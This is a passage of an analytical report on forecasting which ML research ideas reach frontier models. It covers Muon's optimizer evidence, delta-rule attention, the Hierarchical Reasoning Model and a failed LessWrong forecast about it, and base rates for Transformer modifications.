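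*On MUON optimization* (2026) finds that by August 2026, Muon and its variants had become much more common than AdamW among the highest-scoring language models whose optimizers are publicly known. None of these models used any other optimizer. The comparison can't show which optimizers the developers of the leading closed models use.

### Whether the advantage lasts at larger scales

The most thorough case against Muon, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025, after K2 and GLM-4.5 had been released. It compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many earlier comparisons had used a weak AdamW baseline. Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, so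 a new optimizer could look twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text, then extrapolated the best settings to models with 1.2 billion parameters. Muon and similar optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest when trained on eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. With that much text, two related optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook Muon.

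Moonshot tuned its AdamW baseline carefully, so poor tuning doesn't fully explain its much higher figure of about 2x. But as Wen and colleagues point out, Moonshot tested only the amount of training text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers often train on far more because it gives them a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at New York University proposed another explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They suspected that researchers had not adjusted the training settings properly as their models grew. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in estimated compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate in the largest model could erase most of Muon's measured advantage.

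Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used fixed rules to adjust the settings for larger ones. They changed each layer's learning rate according to its dimensions and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. With these rules, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4x up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, the advantage fell below 1.1x in the largest model. They acknowledge that the earlier studies differed in too many ways for one explanation to reconcile them fully. Their largest model is also tiny compared with K2.

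*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the September study by several of the same researchers, found a similar remedy. Ordinary Muon still gave a speedup of only about 10 percent at 1.2 billion parameters. Replacing weight decay with Hyperball, a method that holds the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant, made Muon 20 to 30 percent faster than the baseline, and its lead grew with longer training. Muon with Hyperball also reached a lower loss than AdamW in a test with 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

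The follow-up also reports results from a newer track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts training steps. AdamW reached the target loss in 5,625 steps and Muon in 3,325, which makes Muon look about 1.7 times as fast. But contestants had tuned Muon, while the AdamW figure comes from a single run. Even in a contest designed to prevent weak baselines, a baseline can be weak if nobody is trying to improve it.

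All three groups saw Muon's advantage shrink in larger models and restored at least part of it by controlling the size of the weights or updates. The gain *f*(*C*) therefore depends on both Muon and the rule for adjusting its settings. Extrapolating the first study's decline to a trillion parameters would have been too pessimistic if developers had better rules, and Moonshot had been using its own rule since February 2025.

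### Why developers adopted it anyway

Moonshot and Z.ai released their models before the September study, so they could not have taken it into account. They also had their own tests to rely on. DeepSeek released V4 after the study, but a gain smaller than 2x can still justify changing optimizers. Even a 1.1x gain saves about 9 percent of pretraining compute, and Muon also uses less memory.

Muon may also be more valuable in a large training run than in the experiments that measured its speed. A batch is the text that a model processes before each update. Larger batches let developers divide each step among more chips and finish training sooner, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each token. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) found that this size is smaller for AdamW than for Muon. The Nvidia team used batches of up to 100 million tokens, about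 800 times as large as those in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues had expected small batches to understate the advantage of optimizers like Muon.

Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. They trained it on a trillion tokens with each optimizer, using batches twice as large for Muon as for AdamW. Muon still reached a lower loss and averaged 63.5 on programming tests, compared with 59.0 for AdamW. AdamW scored higher on mathematics, 84.0 to 80.8. This is better evidence about large models than the academic studies offer, though training K2 took about 60 times as much compute.

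Switching to Muon also became easier. PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build neural networks, now includes it and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of scaling the updates.

Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an existing model with Muon brought little benefit if its developers had pretrained it with AdamW. One such model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 85.8 on a mathematics test after fine-tuning with Muon and 89.8 with Adam. This helps explain why DeepSeek adopted Muon later than Moonshot did. DeepSeek's 2025 models all built on a base model from December 2024, so V4 was the company's first good opportunity to switch. An observer who knew this could have predicted that DeepSeek, if it adopted Muon at all, would do so with a new base model.

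### Delta-rule attention

The second method deals with the cost of reading long texts. Full attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. The fixed-size summary in linear attention is a matrix *S*. For each token the model adds the product of the value *vₜ* and the key *kₜ*:

*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *vₜkₜᵀ*

The model looks something up by multiplying *S* by a query. The weakness of this design is that it only adds to *S*. Suppose a text first links a key to the value 3 and later changes that value to 5. If the key has length one, linear attention returns 8, the sum of the old and new values. In a long text, different keys also overlap and corrupt one another's values.

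The delta rule corrects the memory by the size of its mistake. Before storing a new value, the model looks up what the memory currently returns for the key, *Sₜ₋₁kₜ*, and stores only the difference:

*Sₜ* = *Sₜ₋₁* + *βₜ*(*vₜ* − *Sₜ₋₁kₜ*)*kₜᵀ*

The number *βₜ*, which the model learns to choose for each token, sets how much of the error to correct. In the example, the memory returns 3 and the error is 2. With *βₜ* = 1, the model adds 2, so the next lookup returns 5.

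Both parts of the idea are old. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff used the delta rule to train simple networks in 1960. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described "fast weight" networks, in which one network learns to change the weights of another while reading a sequence, with the changing weights serving as short-term memory. Nobody could have forecast a role for them in large language models then, because the models, the text collections and the hardware didn't exist.

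In 2021, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, by Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber, linked the 1991 work to Transformers by showing that linear attention is essentially a fast-weight network of the same kind. The paper also replaced linear attention's additive update with the delta rule. In small language models, the new rule clearly beat ordinary linear attention but did not match full attention. The more useful clue was that the delta rule had fixed a specific, well-understood fault in a method that needs much less compute than full attention, though a reader looking for a better Transformer could reasonably have moved on.

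It also had an obstacle that anyone could have identified in 2021. Each correction depends on what the memory holds after the previous token, so a straightforward program must process training text one token at a time, as a recurrent network does. In June 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues rearranged the calculation into matrix multiplications over whole blocks of tokens, which GPUs do well. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, did better than Mamba, and versions that kept a few ordinary attention layers outperformed a strong Transformer.

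Yang and two Nvidia researchers, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh, added another improvement in December 2024. The delta rule can replace one item precisely, but it is slow to clear out a whole topic that no longer matters. Their Gated DeltaNet multiplies the entire memory by a number *αₜ* between zero and one before making the correction:

*Sₜ* = *αₜSₜ₋₁* + *βₜ*(*vₜ* − *αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ*)*kₜᵀ*

A value of *αₜ* near zero erases almost everything, and a value near one keeps it. At 1.3 billion parameters, this version beat both the earlier delta-rule model and Mamba2. An observer could now have known that the method ran efficiently on GPUs, beat its closest rivals and worked best alongside some full attention, but not whether this would hold in a model 50 times larger.

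Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of the layers of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Moonshot followed in October with Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters. As in Qwen3-Next, a quarter of the layers use full attention. The rest give each channel of the memory its own forgetting rate. Moonshot trained a full-attention model on the same 1.4 trillion tokens for comparison and reported that Kimi Linear did better while needing up to 75 percent less memory to store earlier text.

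Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear were closer to large trials than to flagships. The method reached a flagship in February 2026, when Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5, whose first model had 397 billion parameters. Academic researchers have since taken up Moonshot's version, and *Complex KDA* (2026) aims to extend the range of computations it can express.

MiniMax's return to full attention, in the same month as Kimi Linear, was not direct evidence against the delta rule, because MiniMax's earlier model had used linear attention without it. That model's weakness at multi-step reasoning was still a good reason to test delta-rule models for the same problem.

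### Months or decades

Muon seems to have taken months and delta-rule attention decades, but the difference depends largely on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Muon, until Kimi K2 | Delta-rule attention, until Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Early ancestor | 7 years (the optimizer Shampoo, 2018) | 34 years (fast-weight networks, 1991) |
| First version of the method itself | 9 months (October 2024) | About 4½ years (February 2021) |
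| First test above a billion parameters | Less than 9 months (late 2024) | 15 months (June 2024) |

Muon descends from Shampoo, which also adjusts whole matrices but needs more memory and more complicated calculations. Without its running averages, Shampoo produces the same orthogonalized update as Muon without momentum. In a 2022 paper, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues came even closer to Muon. They orthogonalized gradients and then applied momentum, whereas Muon applies momentum first and uses a faster algorithm to orthogonalize. In their best experimental setup, a well-tuned standard optimizer still beat their method. A forecaster who read that paper would have had good reason to dismiss the idea, even though it needed only those two changes to work well.

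Both methods reached large models soon after researchers had a version that ran efficiently on GPUs and had tested it at around a billion parameters. For a forecaster, such a version is a better signal than the first appearance of the idea. It gives roughly 9 to 15 months of warning, enough to anticipate a change in the next generation of models but not much beyond that. AI may shorten part of this period. When Prime Intellect let AI agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents were very good at searching through optimizers and settings but struggled to find new ideas without human records to build on.

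Small-scale results also give false positives. Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers, including Muon, whose inventors or later users reported speedups of 1.4x to 3x over AdamW. As of September 2025, the only notable adoption they could name was Moonshot's use of Muon in K2. Some of the others may still succeed, but a forecaster who predicted that all ten would be adopted would so far have been wrong about most of them.

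Even a correct prediction of adoption would have been little help in estimating how much the models would improve. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and his colleagues estimated, a 1.1x gain from Muon equals about one month of ordinary progress, a 1.4x gain about four months, and Moonshot's original figure of 2x eight months. Delta-rule attention mainly makes processing long texts more efficient, so its effect is even harder to detect in a general measure of capability.

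## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the forecast built on it

Muon and delta-rule attention had already worked in small language models before large developers adopted them. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had only solved puzzles when a LessWrong user based a forecast about language on it. The forecast included a probability, a deadline and conditions that anyone could check. Other researchers analyzed the model to find out why it worked, so we can check the forecaster's reasoning as well as the outcome.

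### A small network that solves puzzles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented HRM in June 2025. Most of the team worked at Sapient Intelligence, an AI research company in Singapore. HRM has 27 million parameters and consists mainly of two recurrent modules, each a small Transformer that runs several times on the same puzzle. The fast module, *F*, revises its internal state *l* at every step. The slow module, *S*, revises its state *h* only once every *T* steps. If *x* is the puzzle, the updates are

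*l* ← *F*(*l*, *h*, *x*) at every step

*h* ← *S*(*h*, *l*) after every *T* steps

The team modelled this arrangement on the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. They described the slow module as planning and the fast one as working out the details. In the experiments, *T* was 2 and the slow module ran twice, so one pass through the model had four fast updates and two slow ones.

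HRM runs its two modules in an outer loop. Each pass produces a complete answer, and during training the program compares that answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next pass starts from the states the last one reached, so the model can refine its answer up to 16 times, and it also learns when to stop.

HRM attracted the most attention for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 percent in the paper, usually quoted as 41, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. HRM also solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5 percent of a set of large mazes, on which the language models scored zero. It learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000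 examples, without pretraining on text.

The comparison with language models was uneven. The language models were general systems that saw each puzzle for the first time in a prompt. HRM had trained on ARC puzzles, including the example pairs (but not the answers) from the test puzzles. The team also rotated, flipped and recoloured each puzzle to make 1,000 variants, had HRM solve them all, and submitted the two most common answers.

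The paper did include a fairer baseline, an ordinary Transformer of the same size, which scored 21 percent. But this baseline lacked both the fast and slow modules and the outer loop, so the comparison did not show which of the two had nearly doubled HRM's score.

### A forecast of 75 percent

The LessWrong user testingthewaters wrote *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* about two months later. The post placed HRM in a line of research on models that keep learning while they are in use, as people do, and called it the most promising candidate so far. It gave a probability of about 75 percent that, by 1 February 2026, someone would release a model that met four conditions:

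- it did not adapt an existing pretrained Transformer or distil a larger model
- it continued or took inspiration from this line of research
- its language abilities equalled or surpassed those of GPT-4
- it had at least 10 to 100 times fewer parameters than GPT-4.

The post named Sapient as a likely source. In the simplest case, the company would adapt HRM to language, scale it up, and find that "it just works". Because the model had to meet all four conditions, an overall probability of 75 percent requires an average of about 93 percent for each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Few forecasts about a new architecture deserve that much confidence on even one condition.

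Testingthewaters argued mainly from efficiency. They assumed that o3-mini-high had around 100 billion parameters, which would make HRM about 3,700 times smaller, and reasoned that a fraction of that advantage would be enough for a new paradigm. A commenter replied that AlphaZero had perhaps 23 million parameters, about as many as HRM. A network that does only one thing can be very small, so HRM's size was weak evidence of how many parameters a general model would need.

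Another commenter pointed out that the size condition was easy to meet. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with just under 180 billion would count as ten times smaller. Conventional open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters already seemed roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The hard part of the forecast was that a new kind of model would match GPT-4 at such a size.

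A reader opened a Manifold market on whether an efficient HRM-based model would match GPT-4. The price was 12 percent and later 9 percent. The question was somewhat narrower than the forecast, which also allowed for relatives of HRM. Low prices on Manifold are also imprecise because, as one commenter noted, betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small return. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between the market's 9 percent and the forecast's 75 percent.

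### What produced the ARC score

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that were not available online. It scored 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, a result that ARC Prize did not regard as meaningful progress.

The hidden and public puzzles may differ in difficulty, so some variation in scores is normal, though the fall from 41 to 32 percent was on the high side. ARC Prize would have expected a score of 10 percent or less if HRM had only overfitted the public set, and it called 32 percent impressive for such a small model. The original result was therefore largely genuine, but its cause remained in doubt.

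To find the cause, the researchers ran ablations. In one, they replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept everything else, and the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. They had not tuned the Transformer, and HRM used more computation, so the hierarchy may have contributed even less than the gap suggests.

The outer loop mattered much more. A single refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from training with the loop rather than from using it to answer. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one pass per answer still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained without refinement.

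The team then removed 560 of the 960 training puzzles, leaving only the example pairs from the 400 puzzles in the public test. The score fell from 41 to 31 percent, so HRM kept about three-quarters of its performance without training on other puzzle sets. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learned the rules of the puzzles it would be tested on. It compared HRM to an earlier method by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, which trains a new network on each puzzle and scores about 21 percent. Altered copies of the puzzles were also essential, although 300 per puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

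The way HRM takes in a puzzle was especially damaging to the forecast. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and an identification code, not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that code. This version of HRM therefore can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training data. People ask language models questions that nobody anticipated, so a language version would need a different way to take in a task. Sapient told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger sets of similar puzzles, but ARC Prize did not test this.

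These findings weaken the efficiency argument. The 3,700-fold figure compared a network trained on examples from the test puzzles with general models that were not. A careful reader could have discovered much of this before August. The paper describes the training procedure, and a commenter who had read HRM's code raised the same point under the LessWrong post, adding that HRM's 40 percent should be judged alongside Liao and Gu's result. After ARC Prize published its analysis, testingthewaters wrote that the concrete predictions now seemed less likely to come true, but still expected the line of research to matter.

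### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), a paper from Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, showed that HRM's central idea was unnecessary even for puzzles. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with one network of only two layers and 7 million parameters. TRM scored 44.6 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3 and 5.0 percent for HRM.

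Jolicoeur-Martineau also interpreted HRM's two states more simply. The slow state is the model's current answer, and the fast state is its working memory. A model needs both because it would otherwise have to keep its answer in working memory or lose the steps that led to it. On this account, the comparison with the brain adds no further explanation.

Tests on the hard Sudokus supported this view. TRM solved 87.4 percent of them, but only 82.4 percent when it used separate networks for the two roles. How far training traced errors back through the model's repeated steps mattered far more. To save memory, HRM traced them through only the last update of each module. When TRM did the same, its score fell to 56.5 percent, close to HRM's 55.

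These experiments strengthened the case for repeated refinement, but they didn't bring it closer to working on language. Adding layers or a mixture of experts made TRM worse, probably because larger networks overfitted the 1,000 training examples. Language models, by contrast, usually improve as they grow. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes because it had no attention mechanism, and every version could give only one fixed answer to each question. By March 2026, *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) had brought the size down to 2 million parameters. A forecaster watching this work would have seen smaller and smaller models make steady progress on puzzles but show no sign of general ability.

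Repetition did matter for some puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several designs on Sudoku and found that the recurrent ones corrected more and more cells over 16 steps. A plain Transformer still had more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong at the end.

### HRM-Text

Sapient adapted HRM to language. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes the resulting model, which has about 1 billion parameters. Sapient trained it on 40 billion different tokens, repeating some for a total of 60 billion. The final training run took 46 hours on 16 chips, which would cost $1,472 at $2 per chip per hour. The model scored 60.7 percent on the general knowledge test MMLU and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Sapient compared it with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters trained with 96 to 432 times as much compute.

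The team had to change the puzzle solver as well as scale it up. Repeating the same layers many times can make training unstable, so they added a new arrangement of normalisation steps and traced errors back through five updates instead of two. They also dropped the outer loop's learned signal for when to stop.

The training method changed too. Instead of pretraining on ordinary text, HRM-Text trained from the start on pairs of instructions and responses, and learned to predict only the responses. It could also read each instruction in both directions, whereas most language models use only earlier tokens to interpret each token. Sapient tested these changes on HRM and on an ordinary Transformer with the same training compute:

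| Training method | Transformer, MMLU | HRM, MMLU | Transformer, GSM8K | HRM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict instructions and responses | 40.6 | 43.7 | 48.4 | 66.2 |
| Predict responses only | 47.7 | 50.6 | 69.8 | 79.9 |
| Predict responses only, read instructions in both directions | 53.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 | 84.5 |

On MMLU, the new training method added 12.6 points to the Transformer's score, and switching to HRM added another 7.6. Without the new method, HRM led by only 3.1 points. Its lead was larger in mathematics, at 9 to 18 points. Sapient also trained other designs with about the same compute, including Transformers with 3 billion parameters. The best of these scored 56.7 on MMLU, only 4 points behind HRM.

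The same results show that nearly all of the claimed compute savings on MMLU came from the training data and method, which any developer could use with a conventional architecture. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.0 with about 160 times as much compute. Sapient's ordinary 1-billion-parameter Transformer came within 5 points of that score, and the best of the alternatives came within 2.

The training data partly explain how such a small run scored so well. Much of the text came from FLAN and Tasksource, large collections of question-and-answer language tasks. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mimir* that multiple-choice tasks dominated the data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so HRM-Text was trained heavily on a format that is much rarer in ordinary text. Its score is therefore a less reliable guide to how well it would handle the wide range of things people ask a language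 model to do.

Sapient also checked whether test questions had appeared in the training data. For DROP, a reading test, 38 percent of the questions shared at least a fifth of their text with the training data. HRM-Text scored 81.1 percent on the remaining questions, compared with 82.3 percent overall, so direct copying can't explain much of the result.

Some of the training data may have come from larger models. 量子位's *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026), an admiring article from a Chinese technology outlet, stressed that HRM-Text was neither distilled nor fine-tuned. Sapient did start from random weights, but it labels several of its data sources as synthetic. Two of these were collections of solved problems from which Sapient removed long passages of reasoning, most of them written by models trained with reinforcement learning. The $1,472 doesn't include the cost of producing any of this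 data.

Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern Denmark, also tested the finished model. They got nearly the same results as Sapient on most tests, including 58.7 on MMLU and 84.8 on GSM8K. HRM-Text scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test. *HRM-Text-1B*, Sapient Intelligence's download page for the model, says the company had not trained it on code.

Some competing models scored much higher in the Danish tests than Sapient had reported. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Sapient had reported 34.2 percent for the conventional Qwen3.5 2B and 56.2 percent for HRM-Text, while Schneider-Kamp and colleagues measured 55.7 and 56.0 percent. For Ouro 1.4B, another language model that reuses its layers, Sapient had reported 22.4 percent and the Danish tests found 51.6. HRM-Text remained ahead of both models on GSM8K, but its large lead on MATH had depended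 on how Sapient obtained the competitors' scores.

### Attempts to go further

The Danish group used the HRM-Text design to train its own 1.78-billion-parameter model, Mimir. It used a broader mix of data, with more tasks that require a written answer and with examples of code and tool use. Mimir's second version scored 67.4 percent on MMLU and 73.2 on HumanEval. It averaged 77.8 across seven English tests, compared with 77.1 for the conventional Qwen 3.5 9B, but Qwen was well ahead on MMLU, with 79.5, and on mathematics and code.

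Mimir shows that people outside Sapient can make the design work and that it can score above zero on HumanEval. It doesn't show that the architecture caused the improvement, because Schneider-Kamp and colleagues did not train an ordinary Transformer on the same data.

They also tested whether the first version, once trained, could solve more problems if it ran for longer. Extra steps by the fast module brought no clear benefit, and adding a third cycle of the slow module reduced the GSM8K score from 86.7 percent to 0.5 percent. The model apparently depends on the number of cycles used in training, so users can't simply add cycles for harder questions.

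*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the hierarchy more directly. It compared several looped language models, which reuse their layers, trained on the same data and with the same number of parameters. Separate fast and slow states made the models more complicated without reliably improving them. Sapient had found some benefit from separate modules in language, so the question isn't fully settled. But the results from ARC Prize, Jolicoeur-Martineau, and Huang and colleagues all count against the hierarchy as the main cause.

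The evidence for looping itself is stronger. Huang and colleagues compared a looped mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters to a conventional model that had four times as many parameters but used the same amount of computation. The looped model did better on DROP and GSM8K, matched the conventional model on a set of competition mathematics problems, and was competitive on the remaining tests. Its advantage is that it needs less memory, which is valuable to developers but a much smaller gain than a hundredfold saving in compute.

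Sapient's published experiments with HRM-Text stop at 1 billion parameters, and the company left larger models to future work. Others continue to develop the approach. *LoopVL* (2026) uses HRM-Text's code and data to build a model that also interprets images, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) surveys the wider family of looped models. There is no public evidence that a flagship model uses HRM's design.

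### How the forecast did

The forecast was wrong about timing. *2025 in AI predictions* judged the post's opening statement false on 2 January 2026, a month before the deadline. That statement required a model that constantly learns, but the four conditions behind the 75 percent figure did not, so they should be judged separately.

They failed too. Perhaps the closest candidate before the deadline was the Ouro family, which was released in October 2025 and owes more to earlier looped Transformers than to HRM. Its 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 74.5 percent on MMLU in the Danish tests, whereas OpenAI had reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023. HRM-Text was released more than three months after the deadline and scored 60.7 percent. It is also a base model, so it would need further training to serve as an assistant.

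The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 75 percent for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.56, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. Manifold's forecasts of 12 and 9 percent each score about 0.01. One question isn't enough to show that the market is generally better, but its traders were right to give little weight to a strong result on puzzles.

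The forecast was also mostly wrong about the mechanism. Testingthewaters expected models that learn continuously and have effectively no limit on how much they can take into account. HRM itself was trained conventionally on a fixed dataset. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* lists HRM's ARC training as 100,000 passes through the data in batches of 768. HRM-Text's weights don't change while people use it, and it can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. The part that has held up is repeated computation with the same weights, which the post did mention, but the Universal Transformer had already used it in 2018.

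The forecast was most accurate about the direction HRM would take. Sapient, the company it named, turned HRM into a language model 11 months after the original paper. Some commenters thought the inventors would already have applied HRM to language if they could. They were right about the six months in question, but their argument would have been a poor guide to the following year. A forecaster who predicted only that HRM would produce a usable small language model by mid-2026 would have been correct.

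It is less clear whether HRM has transferred to language in the stricter sense of improving on a strong baseline. HRM did better in Sapient's comparisons with equal compute, but Sapient invented HRM, tested only small models, and used an unusual training method. Comparing HRM at 10 billion parameters or more with ordinary and looped Transformers trained on the same data would be much more informative than another high score from a small model.

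Even a model that met all four conditions would only have matched a flagship model from March 2023 at a lower cost. To expect gains beyond the flagships of 2026, a forecaster would also have needed evidence that the design's advantage lasts or grows with scale, and neither the puzzle results nor HRM-Text provided any.

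## How often promising results fail, and who can spot the successes

A forecaster can't predict whether the next promising preprint will prove useful from single cases such as HRM, which has not reached a flagship model, or Muon, which has reached several large ones. The forecaster needs to know what share of comparable published results later proved useful. Success stories can't be used to calculate that share because they leave out the total number of results. The best evidence comes from teams that took a whole group of published methods and tested each one in the same way.

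### How many Transformer modifications hold up

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues compared 51 variants of the Transformer with a baseline of 223 million parameters. They rebuilt each variant in one codebase, kept the training settings fixed and tested them on several language tasks. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement, although the papers proposing them had largely reported gains.

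By a rough count from the team's loss figures, 15 of the 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, but only eight beat it by more than 1 percent. Five of those eight were versions of the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformations of a layer's input together. The other three, including two mixtures of experts, had about two to five times as many parameters as the baseline.

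Mistakes in rebuilding the methods probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. Poor tuning may explain some failures. The team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline. A method's benefit may also depend on details of the software around it. This explanation fits the pattern of successes better, since several of the methods that worked came from the codebase the team was using.

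The methods that did well in this test were widely adopted afterwards. Gated linear units are now standard in open-weight models, as is RMS normalisation, a simpler form of normalisation that also did well in 2021. Mixtures of experts spread too. The methods that did poorly are harder to judge, because one of them, the Universal Transformer, is an ancestor of the looped models that Huang and colleagues made competitive in 2026.

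Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer methods in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, testing 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance. Six changes scored above that range, six below it, and seven within it.

Testing many methods also makes it likely that a useless one will look good by chance. If each of 19 useless methods has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a stricter threshold, which only two methods passed. One, HybridNorm, failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, which gives tokens of below-average relevance no weight in the attention mechanism, raised the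 average score by 0.9 percentage points.

Only one method in 19 passed the strict test, but large developers use some of the methods that failed. QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys before the model compares them, missed the threshold, but Alibaba built it into Qwen3. A gate on the output of attention, tested together with QK-Norm, made no detectable difference, but Alibaba uses such a gate in Qwen3-Next. Hyper-connections, which replace the single path between layers with several parallel ones, scored 2 points below the baseline and broke down at 3 billion parameters. The rewired layers in DeepSeek-V4 are a version of hyper-connections that the Sinkhorn-Knopp step keeps stable.

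Zhao and colleagues had tested a simplified form of hyper-connections, and they did not tune the settings for any method. They acknowledge that some of the methods that failed in their tests may help at larger scales. Their result is best read as the share of well-known methods that help a small model without tuning. The share that will ever help a large model could be several times higher.

Other counts, including Pan's survey of reinforcement learning papers and the comparison of optimizers by Wen and colleagues, use different starting groups and different definitions of success:

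| Starting group | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 769 reinforcement learning preprints from 2025 (Pan) | Inclusion in a public training framework | 4% |
| 51 Transformer variants (Narang and colleagues) | Loss more than 1 percent below the baseline | 16% |
| 19 Transformer changes (Zhao and colleagues) | Clear gain at 1.2 billion parameters that survived at 3 billion | 5% |
| 10 optimizers (Wen and colleagues) | Notable adoption by September 2025 | 10% |

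The last three groups contain methods that were already prominent enough for someone to test, so the success rate among all preprints is probably lower. Pan started with a much broader group but used an easier definition of success. Nobody has measured the share of papers that improve frontier models. A forecaster could reasonably start with a chance of about 1 percent or less for an ordinary preprint and 5 to 15 percent for a method that has already attracted serious attention.

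Looking only at successes distorts the base rate and makes common features of research look like signs of promise. Most experts dismissed neural networks for decades, and mixtures of experts took 34 years to catch on, but these examples don't show that neglect is a good sign. Suppose that 80 percent of useful methods and 95 percent of useless ones go unnoticed for five years. Being unnoticed that long would then be evidence against a method, even though most successes had gone unnoticed too. A forecaster needs to know how common a feature is among failures, but very few people write histories of failed methods.

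### When a method has failed and when it is only late

Two of the field's best-known disappointments are capsule networks and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. Geoffrey Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst published a working capsule network in 2017. A capsule outputs a list of numbers rather than the single number a conventional unit outputs. These numbers define an arrow in space, whose length gives the probability that a certain object or part is present and whose direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Capsules for parts predict what capsules for whole objects should output, and the network strengthens connections where these predictions agree.

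The capsule network misread only 0.25 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits and was good at separating overlapping digits. But on small colour photographs, a group of seven such networks misclassified 10.6 percent, far worse than the best conventional networks of the time. Hooker argued that unsuitable chips may have been one reason. In 2023 Matthias Mitterreiter and colleagues found another possible reason, which was that many capsules stopped receiving a useful training signal and dropped out as the networks were made deeper. They also found no sign of the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be the design's advantage, and concluded that the design most likely could not scale beyond toy examples.

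Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, attracted similar excitement in April 2024. Ziming Liu and colleagues based them on a theorem from the 1950s, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

*f*(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(*x_p*))

A conventional layer has an adjustable weight on each connection and applies a fixed function to the sum of the weighted inputs, whereas a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has an adjustable curve on each connection. Liu and colleagues found that small KANs could fit mathematical formulas and solve equations from physics more accurately than much larger conventional networks, though they trained about ten times more slowly.

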